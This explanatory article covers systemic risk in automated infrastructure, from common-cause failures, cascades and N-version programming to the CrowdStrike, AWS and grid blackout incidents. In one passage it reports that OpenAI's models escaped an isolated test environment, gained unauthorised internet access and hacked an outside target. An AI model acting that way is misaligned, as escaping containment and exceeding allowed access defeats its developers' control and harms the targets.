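# Cybersecurity of highly automated systems: single points of failure, systemic risk and the idea of an "AI Chernobyl"

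## What do "single point of failure", "systemic risk" and "AI Chernobyl" mean?

Automated control is software that reads sensors, decides and acts on a physical or logistical process without a person approving each step. It keeps power grids in balance, fills water tanks, routes trains and moves oil through pipelines. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to the office computers that handle email and invoices. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that operational technology is used in all sixteen sectors that the United States classes as critical infrastructure, including finance and health care.

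Many organisations in those sectors buy the same controllers, rent the same cloud services and install the same updates, so one fault or attack can stop many systems at once. The terms for this come from reliability engineering, computer security and financial regulation, which do not always use them in the same way. "AI Chernobyl" is a looser phrase from public debate for a rare, very large and visible disaster that people attribute to AI.

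### A pump and its control loop

A town might pump water from a well up to a tank on a hill. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer in the pump house. The controller compares the reading with a target called the set point, such as 80 percent full. If the level is too low, the controller sends a command to an actuator, which in this case is the switch on the pump's motor. The pump runs, the level rises, and the loop repeats with the new reading. An operator watches the system on a screen and can change the set point or take over by hand.

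According to NIST, loops of this kind repeat at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes. People often cannot match that speed or regularity, which is one reason to automate. The result of one loop can also serve as the set point of another. For example, a scheduling program might raise the tank's target at night, when electricity is cheap, and lower it during the day. The pump's controller will follow whatever target it receives unless an engineer has programmed limits into it.

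Over the decades engineers have inserted ordinary computing into physical machinery, often in place of mechanical controls, and a pump today is likely to sit inside several further layers:

- Remote access lets a technician diagnose and repair the controller from somewhere else.
- Cloud services, meaning rented computers in a distant data centre, store the readings and may compute the schedule.
- Software updates arrive from the manufacturer, usually the same code for every controller of that model.
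- Learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on past data and not from rules that an engineer wrote, may forecast the town's demand and choose the set point.

Each layer saves money or labour but also enlarges the attack surface, the places where an outsider can put data or commands into a system. The old pump house had little more than a door to attack. Adding a learned model extends the attack surface to the data the model takes in, and bad data can cause harm even when nobody is malicious. *AI Accidents*, a brief by Arnold and Toner (2021) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a hypothetical engineer at a grid operator who, while debugging, puts simulated figures into a public data feed. The figures show a huge surplus of electricity. In response, a power company's learned model shuts down several large plants within seconds, and the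 region loses power.

### Failing alone, together or in sequence

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system. If a town has only one water pump, that pump is a single point of failure, and so are the level sensor, the controller and the power line to the pump house. The usual solution is a spare. Nuclear engineers follow a rule called the single failure criterion, which requires a system to do its job despite any single failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out this rule in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022). Designers usually meet it with two or more independent systems that serve the same function.

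How much a backup helps depends heavily on whether it fails independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two pumps is out of order on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, both are out on one day in ten thousand, or about once in 27 years. If a flood also disables the whole pump house on one day in a thousand, both are out on about eleven days in ten thousand, eleven times as often. A third pump in the same building would reduce that only to about ten days.

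The flood is a common cause, and it produces a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once from one shared cause. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, notes that these failures affect items that would otherwise be considered independent. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, warns that a classical reliability model may therefore dangerously underestimate risk, because the shared cause creates a new single point of failure despite the spares. Software is a likely single point of failure of this kind. If both pumps have the same model of controller and both controllers install the same faulty update, both pumps fail and the town loses its water.

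In a cascade, by contrast, each failure causes the next. If one pump seizes, the other takes on the full load, overheats and cuts out an hour later. In an example from NIST, a power company loses the microwave radio network that carries its monitoring data. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance spreads through the grid as a blackout, which can then stop refineries, pipelines and water treatment works. At the end of that chain, the town's pump might stop only because it has no electricity.

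Sources disagree on how to separate common-cause failures from cascades. IAEA's definition of common-cause failure includes cases where the shared cause is itself a cascading effect of another failure in the plant. The international standard reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure* is stricter and excludes failures that are consequences of each other. The stricter definition seems more useful because the remedies differ. Using different kinds of spares, or putting them in different places, helps against a common cause, while slack helps against a cascade. For example, a tank that holds two days' water gives the operator two days to repair the pump. Engineers call parts tightly coupled when the connection between them leaves little time or slack to stop a disturbance, as when the pump feeds the taps directly.

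One event can disrupt several systems that don't depend on each other, so a diagram of which systems supply which others would not show the risk. In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly describe a bridge with a power line and a fibre-optic cable underneath. The traffic has no effect on the electricity or on the messages in the cable, but damage to the bridge can disrupt all three.

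Systemic risk is the risk that a local failure disables a whole sector or several sectors. Two failed pumps in one town are a local problem, but a faulty update that reaches a thousand towns running the same controller on the same night threatens the whole water sector. These towns are an example of monoculture, the condition in which most members of a population use the same software, supplier or model.

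### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers treat accidents as a safety problem and attacks as a security problem. According to the IAEA's glossary, there is no exact distinction between the two. Security concerns intentional acts, while safety concerns harmful consequences whatever their cause. In practice, the same weakness often allows both accidents and attacks. Suppose the pump's controller accepts any set point sent over the network without checking that the value is possible. An operator could overflow the tank by typing 800 instead of 80, and an intruder with a stolen password could overflow it on purpose. A programmed limit on the set point would prevent both.

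The two differ most in whether probabilities can be estimated. Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently a part breaks or a river floods. The IAEA considers it very unlikely that the likelihood of deliberate acts can be quantified, because they depend on human decisions and not on random processes. The figure of one day in ten thousand for two independent pumps doesn't account for someone who can switch off both. NIST similarly notes that designers usually build a lot of redundancy into the systems that supervise pumps and substations remotely, but that it may not be enough against a malicious attack.

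Good safety design can even help an attacker. Much equipment is fail-safe, which means that when something fails, it enters a state assumed to be harmless, usually a stop. A pump that stops whenever its readings look wrong protects its motor, but it also lets anyone who can corrupt the readings cut off the town's water, so the stopped state is not harmless. A fail-operational design instead keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced capacity. For example, a mechanical float switch could keep the tank roughly full when the electronics fail.

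### The Carnegie account of systemic cyber risk

*Systemic Cyber Risk*, a 2022 primer by Forscey, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the idea of systemic risk to computer networks. It defines systemic cyber risk as the chance that one failure in a network spreads in "widening ripples" until the damage is catastrophic. It gives two examples from late 2021, one that attackers exploited and one that was purely an accident.

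On 24 November 2021 Chinese researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, an obscure software utility inside millions, perhaps billions, of devices. The flaw could give intruders full control of a machine with little effort. Volunteer programmers took two weeks to release a fix, by which time the hacking had begun, and they then had to release two more. Many organisations struggled to apply the fixes because Log4j was buried under layers of other software. The extent of the harm is less clear, and in early 2022 it was still too soon to assess the damage, according to the Carnegie paper.

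The other event was a six-hour outage at Facebook on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, someone at the company entered a wrong command, which a bug in its auditing software failed to block, and the command disconnected every data centre. In response, the servers that the rest of the internet uses to find Facebook stopped announcing their own addresses, and billions of users lost access to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The network failure also kept Facebook's staff from reaching the affected systems, remotely or in person, to restore them.

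Forscey and colleagues use "contagion" for identical copies of a component failing together or in quick succession, and "chain reaction" for one component's failure spreading to whatever depends on it. These terms are close to what engineers call common-cause failure and cascade. Log4j fits contagion fairly well, as the Facebook outage does chain reaction. The two can also combine, as they would if the faulty update in a thousand towns led hospitals and factories to close for lack of water.

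On this account, computer networks mainly add scale and intent to the older engineering picture. Millions of machines share the same remotely reachable flaw, so attacking the thousandth victim takes almost no extra effort. Patient attackers also search for the hidden point on which many others depend, which can make an improbable sequence of events nearly certain.

According to the primer, there is no accepted definition of systemic cyber risk. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, looks for risks to the nation's critical functions, the European Systemic Risk Board looks for threats to financial stability and the wider economy, and many insurers look for losses too large and too correlated to insure. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, after which the company shut down fuel pipelines serving the US East Coast, might count as systemic for CISA but not for the other two. In 2017,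 the insurer Swiss Re's research institute held that no cyber event had ever been systemic, while the analytics firm Cyberhedge called the later breach of the software company SolarWinds systemic. Forscey and colleagues judged in 2022 that no cyber event had come close to the financial crisis of 2008 or the COVID-19 pandemic. A claim that systemic cyber events have or have not happened is therefore of little use unless the speaker says which system would have to fail.

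### Three things people mean by "AI Chernobyl"

"AI Chernobyl" has the same trouble in a worse form, since the people who use it disagree about what kind of event it names.

An "AI Chernobyl" can mean a malfunction in which an automated system does great harm without an attacker. Arnold and Toner write about this case and leave out deliberate misuse. They cite the 1986 reactor accident as a disaster that looks predictable and preventable in hindsight. In one of their scenarios, a chemical plant relies on a learned model to judge when its exhaust vents can safely stay open. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, the model keeps classifying the conditions as safe, and a cloud of chlorine drifts toward the city. The scenarios are fictional, though most are based on real incidents. They illustrate how such an accident could happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

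It can also mean an attack that people carry out with AI, even if the target contains none. The town's pump could have a twenty-year-old controller with hand-written rules, and the attackers would use AI to help find the flaw.

"AI Chernobyl" can also mean the political aftermath of an AI disaster. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (March 2025) describes such a moment as "a public backlash that could cripple AI development". A large system failure or a sophisticated attack could trigger it, but the term refers to the reaction. The article's nuclear history suggests that the reaction can be out of proportion to the harm. It links the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown less deadly than Chernobyl, with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. That link is a statistical association, and other factors may also have slowed construction.

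The relevant evidence depends on whether the term refers to a malfunction or an attack. For a malfunction, it is outage records, accident investigations and tests of how learned models behave on data unlike their training data. For an attack, it is what intruders have done to infrastructure and how much AI tools help them. A pump's twenty years without a fault is very weak evidence that it can withstand an attack. Some events fit both senses. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into a target outside that environment. This was an attack in its effect and a failure of control on the developer's side. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, in a commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank, call it the first publicly known incident of its kind.

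If "AI Chernobyl" means an accident that causes a backlash against AI, the relevant evidence is opinion polls, new laws and cancelled projects, and engineering evidence hardly matters. A modest accident with dramatic pictures might qualify when a costlier but scattered failure would not.

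## Why do automated systems fail at the same time?

Most infrastructure consists of separate machines that each do a small part of the work, so a malfunction or an attack on the scale of Chernobyl would usually have to stop many of them at once. Average failure rates are of very little use for estimating how likely machines are to fail together.

If the 1,000 machines in a fleet each stop on one day in 1,000, independently of one another, one stops per day on average, and on about 37 percent of days none does. Ten or more stop on the same day about once in 25,000 years. The probability that exactly 100 stop on one day has about 160 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The fleet's owner could keep a handful of spares and practically never run out.

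Now suppose that the machines stop only for one shared reason, such as a faulty update, which occurs on one day in 1,000. The average is still one stop per day, but no machines stop on 999 of those days, and all 1,000 stop on the other, when the spares are useless. This happens about once every 2.7 years, so an owner with two years of records has an almost even chance of having seen no failure.

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when machines fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. For n machines that each stop with probability p, the variance of the daily number of stops, a measure of how widely it swings around its average, is:

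variance = n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 between the failures of any two machines would be very hard to notice by watching just two of them. In a fleet of 1,000, it makes the variance in the number of failures about eleven times what it would be if the machines failed independently, because the fleet contains almost half a million pairs.

### The beta factor

The simplest correction for shared causes in nuclear risk analysis is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failures into a share, β, from causes that disable all its redundant copies at once, and a remainder that strikes each copy separately. For two controllers that each fail with probability p:

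P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.001 and β is zero, the chance that both controllers fail is one in a million. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the first term alone is one in 10,000, so a double failure becomes about a hundred times as likely. A third controller, like the third pump in the flooded building, would not reduce that term. Making each controller ten times as reliable would make a double failure only about ten times less likely, rather than the hundred times expected if failures were independent. It may be cheaper to reduce β by separating the controllers.

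The figure of a tenth is only an illustration. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates from the records of US nuclear plants, where analysts now mostly use successors of the beta factor. One of these, the alpha-factor model, estimates what fraction of failure events disable exactly one component in a group, exactly two, and so on, so it can represent a cause that disables two pumps out of four. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, an estimated 1.07 percent of events disable two pumps. Each such event counts as two pump failures, so in a pair of pumps about 2 percent of individual failures are shared. With p at 0.001, both pumps would then fail about 21 times in a million, which is still about twenty times as often as if their failures were independent.

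The share also depends on the cause. For the same pump failure, it is about 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental, such as smoke, debris or abnormal temperatures, and about 1.5 percent when the cause is a design or manufacturing fault.

These estimates are getting harder to make, partly because analysts have less data. According to Ma and colleagues, the US plants recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Digital controls add a different difficulty. Redundant copies of a program can fail together, as two pumps can, but one digital fault can also disable several kinds of equipment in different systems. Ma and colleagues would model this second kind of failure as an explicit dependency in the plant's risk model, not as a percentage of failures. The US nuclear regulator had commissioned a study of digital controls, but it was unfinished when they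 wrote.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming is meant to keep one design error from disabling every copy of a program. Several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, the programs run in parallel, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. Some systems run only two programs and check whether their outputs disagree. On the Airbus A310, a large enough disagreement disconnects the automatic control of the slats and flaps. In a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement turns the signals red.

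The expected gain depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of a program that had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Nine versions came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more random cases and compared each version's 241 results per case with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

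Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases, and six of those never failed. However, two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two occasions. The chance of a gap this large under independence is negligible, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

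About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Copying does not explain this well, since programs from both universities failed on the same cases. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

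The experiment was limited to one problem and to programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Proponents of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption implies, not that they are useless.

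### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed how programs can fail together even when they are written independently. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that competent people might write from one specification. For an input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of these programs that would get x wrong. This is in effect the difficulty of x. Now pick two programs at random. On the particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and since the picks are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². Users supply easy and hard inputs, so the overall probability of a double failure is the average of θ² over all the inputs that arrive. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives:

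P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the answer under independence. The variance is the penalty, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while a tenth of all programs fail on each of the remaining 1 percent. The mean failure probability is 0.001, as it was for the controllers above. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, compared with one in a million if they failed independently. A beta factor of a tenth gives practically the same result, but here the programs share only the problem they solve, and no flood or common power supply disables them both.

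Knight and Leveson's published counts allow a rough check of the size of this effect. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs of their programs, both programs in a pair failed on about 13 cases in a million. The square of the average failure rate is only about 0.5 in a million, so nearly all of the double failures come from the variance. When one program in a random pair failed, the other also failed about 2 percent of the time. Running two programs is therefore still considerably better than running one, and the experiment does not show that diversity achieves nothing.

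Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how varying difficulty affects majority voting. In one example, with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, voting among five versions reduced failures by about two orders of magnitude. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than five orders of magnitude. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions instead of five. Voting can even increase failures on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a single random program fails with probability 0.6 and a majority of three fails with probability 0.648, and adding more voters raises the probability further. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements and chose these distributions for illustration, so the results are possible but not necessarily typical.

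Testing doesn't entirely prevent different versions of a program from failing together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. For the most critical systems, the remaining risk is also impractical to measure because failures are so rare. A system that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before its first failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently at very high levels of reliability.

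Cost was long the main practical objection to N-version programming, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Developers can now afford more versions, but versions written by similar models may well have similar errors.

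### The monoculture debate

Computers that belong to different owners can also fail at the same time. In September 2003, seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for an American trade association on the security risk of Microsoft's dominance. They argued that when nearly everyone runs the same operating system, one flaw exposes nearly everyone, and they compared this with planting a single crop. According to the digital rights group EDRi, they also recommended government intervention. Geer lost his job at the security firm @stake over the report. The firm said he had not obtained its approval to publish it.

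In a companion essay, *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) added that farming monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser to keep going. The computing equivalent would presumably be an ever larger effort to find and fix flaws before someone exploits them.

The usual reply is that one well-maintained product may be better than several weak ones. A large supplier can afford more testing and faster repairs, and its customers have to learn only one system. Suppose that 1,000 towns run the same pump controller and that attackers find a way to disable it once in twenty years. All 1,000 towns then lose their water at once, which averages 50 towns a year. If the towns instead divide equally among four products of the same quality, outages are four times as frequent but each affects only 250 towns, so the average is still 50 a year. If the four products are weaker, and attackers disable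 each of them once in two years, the average rises to 500 towns a year.

Whether four products are better than a single good one depends on how harm grows with the number of towns affected. If 250 towns without water are a quarter as bad as 1,000, the single good product is clearly better. If neighbouring towns can send tankers and repair crews to 250 towns but nobody is left to help 1,000, four products can be better. The choice also depends on what an attacker wants, because four products offer more places to find a flaw that disables some towns, but disabling all of them requires a flaw in every product.

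Software diversity helps only where one product can stand in for another. An office that needs three different products to work at the same time is exposed to the flaws of all three. Different brands can also contain the same components, as the Log4j flaw showed, so counting brands can overstate diversity.

A compromise is to keep one product but make its copies differ, so an attack that relies on the internal layout of one copy may fail on another. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft had announced in March 2006 that it would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista. Geer saw Microsoft's direction as a vindication but insisted that the risks of the monoculture remained. Scrambling doesn't protect against a faulty update or a flaw that doesn't depend on layout.

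### Overload without a shared fault

Parts can also fail together without sharing a flaw. Suppose three power lines, each with a capacity of 100 units, supply a city. If each carries 60 and one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its power. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other two are left with 120 each, which exceeds their capacity, so they disconnect and the city loses power. This would happen even if a different manufacturer had built each line.

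If any one of the three lines fails, the other two can carry 200 units together, so the system survives only if the total load is at most 200, or about 67 per line. In general, n equal lines survive the loss of one if each carries no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is 90 percent for ten lines. Larger groups therefore need less spare capacity per line to survive a single failure, although ten lines at 90 percent won't survive losing two.

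An operator who looks only at individual lines could easily miss the danger. At a load of 80, every line is within its limits, and the lines at 60 might look like a waste of money, but at 80 the system can no longer absorb the failure of a line. If one fails, the operator can still prevent a blackout by disconnecting 40 of the 240 units of demand, provided there is time to do so before the remaining lines trip.

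The example assumes that the remaining lines share the extra load equally. In a real grid, the flow depends on the electrical properties of the lines, and one line may receive much more than an equal share. Two lines can then fail one after the other even if their combined capacity is enough for the whole load.

### Networks that depend on each other

A failure can also travel back and forth between two systems. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which power stations supply servers with electricity and the servers control power stations. When a station fails, the servers it supplies fail, then the stations those servers control, and so on until more than half of the system has failed.

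The best-known mathematical treatment is *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), published in *Nature* the following year. It models two networks with the same number of nodes, such as power stations in one and computers in the other. Random links connect the nodes within each network, and every node depends on exactly one partner in the other network. When a random fraction of the nodes fails, their partners fail too. Some surviving nodes are then cut off from the main cluster of their own network. The model counts these as failed, so their partners also fail, which breaks up the other network further. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

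Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and S the fraction still working at the end. In a single random network, a node has no link to the main cluster with probability e^(−kS). It works if it survived the damage and has at least one such link:

S = p (1 − e^(−kS))

With two networks, the node needs a link to the main cluster in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other. For networks with equal k, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to:

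S = p (1 − e^(−kS))²

The square changes how the system collapses. When S is small, the right-hand side for a single network is roughly pkS, so the working cluster can shrink smoothly as the damage increases, vanishing when pk reaches 1. For two networks, the right-hand side is roughly pk²S², which is far smaller than S when S is small. A small working cluster therefore can't sustain itself, and the system either keeps a large one or loses everything.

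Two interdependent networks collapse when pk falls below 2.4554, where p is the fraction of nodes that survive the initial random failure and k is the average number of links per node. If nodes have four links on average, the pair collapses after about 39 percent of nodes fail, while a single network keeps a main cluster until about 75 percent have failed. At the pair's threshold, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31 percent to practically zero. Close to the threshold, the cascade also passes through many rounds, so a system that is about to collapse completely can seem to have nearly settled.

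Many networks have a few hubs with a great many links. Such networks usually survive random damage well, because most failures hit unimportant nodes and the hubs hold the rest together. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, in the interdependent model, these hub-based networks are more fragile than networks with evenly spread links, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail when that partner does.

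These results rest on strong assumptions, which Buldyrev and colleagues state and make partly for simplicity, so the number 2.4554 is not a safety limit for any real grid. In the model, every node has exactly one partner and no backup, whereas a real control centre may have batteries or a second supply. Nodes are paired at random, so an important hub is as likely as any other node to depend on a weak partner, which a sensible engineer would try to avoid. Any node outside the main cluster counts as failed, although part of a real grid can sometimes run as an island. The model also leaves out flow and capacity, so it treats the three lines at 60 and the three lines at 80 the same.

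Later research relaxes some of these assumptions. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, cites models in which flow shifts between parts and models with reinforced nodes. The 2010 paper with the power stations and servers also covers networks that depend on each other only in part. If some nodes can work without a partner, the right-hand side of the equation again contains a term proportional to S, and with few enough dependent nodes the decline becomes gradual. Batteries in enough control centres could therefore keep those centres running and also turn a sudden collapse of both networks into a partial one.

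## What happens when shared software or a shared power supply fails?

On 19 July 2024 one faulty data file sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The file came from CrowdStrike, an American security company whose program Falcon monitors computers for signs of intrusion. No attacker was involved. The outage is a clear example of a common-cause failure in software, and CrowdStrike later published a detailed account of it.

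### One file on 8 million computers

Falcon receives two kinds of update. The first is new program code, which goes through long testing, including a certification programme for Windows. The second is small files of patterns that describe new attack techniques. CrowdStrike sends these between code releases, and the code already on the computer interprets them, so the company can respond to a new threat without changing the code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the patterns and the code.

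In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern for its Falcon security software. Its definition listed 21 fields to compare, but the code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new pattern contained a specific criterion for that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed with it.

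Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

- The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field.
- The stress test used a pattern designed to match any value, so it didn't reveal the problem either.
- A validator examined each new file before release, but it compared the file with the definition, which wrongly promised 21 values.
- The code on the computer had no bounds check, a test that the requested position actually lies within the list.
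- The Windows certification used whatever pattern files were current at the time, so it could not cover later ones.

Most of these layers of protection relied on the same wildcard or the same wrong number, so they were far less independent than they looked. Earlier patterns of the new type had also worked without trouble, but none of them used the field in question, so their success was no evidence about it.

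CrowdStrike did not release such files in stages at the time, so it could not spot crashes on a small group of computers and stop the release. Repair took much longer than release. Falcon starts early in the boot process to catch malicious software that also starts early. A computer that crashes at that point may never run long enough to download a corrected file, and then someone has to repair it by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97 percent of Windows installations were back online on 24 July and about 99 percent on 29 July. These are percentages of all installations online before the update, including any that never crashed, so the share of affected computers back online was probably lower.

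CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS do not use the file and kept working. The file was a common cause of failure for the Windows computers, and CrowdStrike's release process was a single point of failure for its customers as a group.

### An empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, databases and other services from its data centres. On 19 and 20 October 2025, many of its services in northern Virginia failed for more than fourteen hours. The outage began with one record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates the names of internet services into the numerical addresses of their machines.

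The record belonged to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so AWS leaves the updating of its addresses to software. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs. The Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses to use, and the Enactor puts the latest plan into effect. For safety, three copies of the Enactor run in separate locations. Two of them, here called A and B, collided as follows:

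1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, began to apply it, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor B started a clean-up that deletes very old plans. At the same time, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
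4. The clean-up deleted Enactor A's plan as too old, although that plan was now in force. This removed every address from the record.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The empty record also left the system inconsistent, so no Enactor could apply another plan and people had to repair it. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but they all wrote to the same record and so could collide, which a single Enactor could not have done.

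The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. The original fault was therefore present for less than a fifth of the outage, and the rest was due to further failures it had triggered.

The failure then spread to EC2, which rents out virtual computers. EC2's management software holds a "lease" on each physical server and relies on DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases ran out. Virtual computers that were already running carried on, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing and went back into the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

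A system can be busy and get nothing done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software can complete 100 leases a minute, divides its capacity equally among all pending attempts, and abandons any that take longer than five minutes. With 300 attempts pending, all of them finish in three minutes. With 10,000 pending, each would need 100 minutes, so all of them expire after five and start again. Repairing the original fault doesn't help at this point, because the queue has to shrink first. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

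The new virtual computers then had to wait for their network connections, because a backlog had built up there too. This disrupted the load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines and regularly test whether each one is healthy. New computers that were not yet connected failed these tests, so the load balancers withdrew sound equipment and returned it at the next successful test. Some applications lost so much capacity that the remaining machines could not carry the load, like the power lines at 80 units in the previous section. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic withdrawals. Withdrawing a machine that appears faulty is a sensible fail-safe rule for one machine, but it can do harm when many sound machines appear faulty at once.

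The messaging service Signal was down for hours, heise online's *AWS Outage* reported. The outage also affected some AWS customers far from Virginia. Redshift, a data-analysis service, had a defect that briefly kept its customers in every region from using one kind of login, which depended on a system in Virginia. AWS customers also could not open support cases. The support centre had moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass an account database that failed to respond. But the database responded with invalid data, and the support centre locked out legitimate users.

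### Two blackouts, in Ohio and in Spain

AWS's engineers knew within an hour what had broken, but on 14 August 2003 the Ohio power company FirstEnergy did not understand that its grid was deteriorating. Its alarm and logging software had failed at about 2:14 p.m., according to BTW Media. When an alarm program stops, operators see no alarms, just as when the grid is healthy.

A tree caused the first high-voltage line to fail at 3:05 p.m. Over the next hour, more lines failed in FirstEnergy's area, power shifted to the remaining lines, and the voltage fell. A few minutes after 4 p.m., the failures spread across the region. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts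 for more than a week.

The alarm software was not a single point of failure in the 2003 blackout, since the grid stayed within its operating limits for about 50 minutes after the software failed. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American reliability organisation NERC, rejects outright the explanation that the software was to blame for the whole blackout. It attributes the disaster to people and organisations, including those that should have kept trees away from the lines. The loss of the software probably mattered because it made a cascade harder to notice while there was still time to stop it. The task force's final report concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

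The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was also a cascade, but it was much faster, and the voltage rose instead of falling. It was the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind there. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Specialists from two unaffected operators led the panel, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

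The voltage of a grid depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth to build up electric and magnetic fields but delivers no net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Long lines that carry little current produce reactive power and raise the voltage. Operators or automatic controls therefore have to adjust absorption as conditions on the grid change.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed these oscillations by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside the country. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. From 12:32 p.m. the voltage climbed again as several large wind and solar plants reduced their output.

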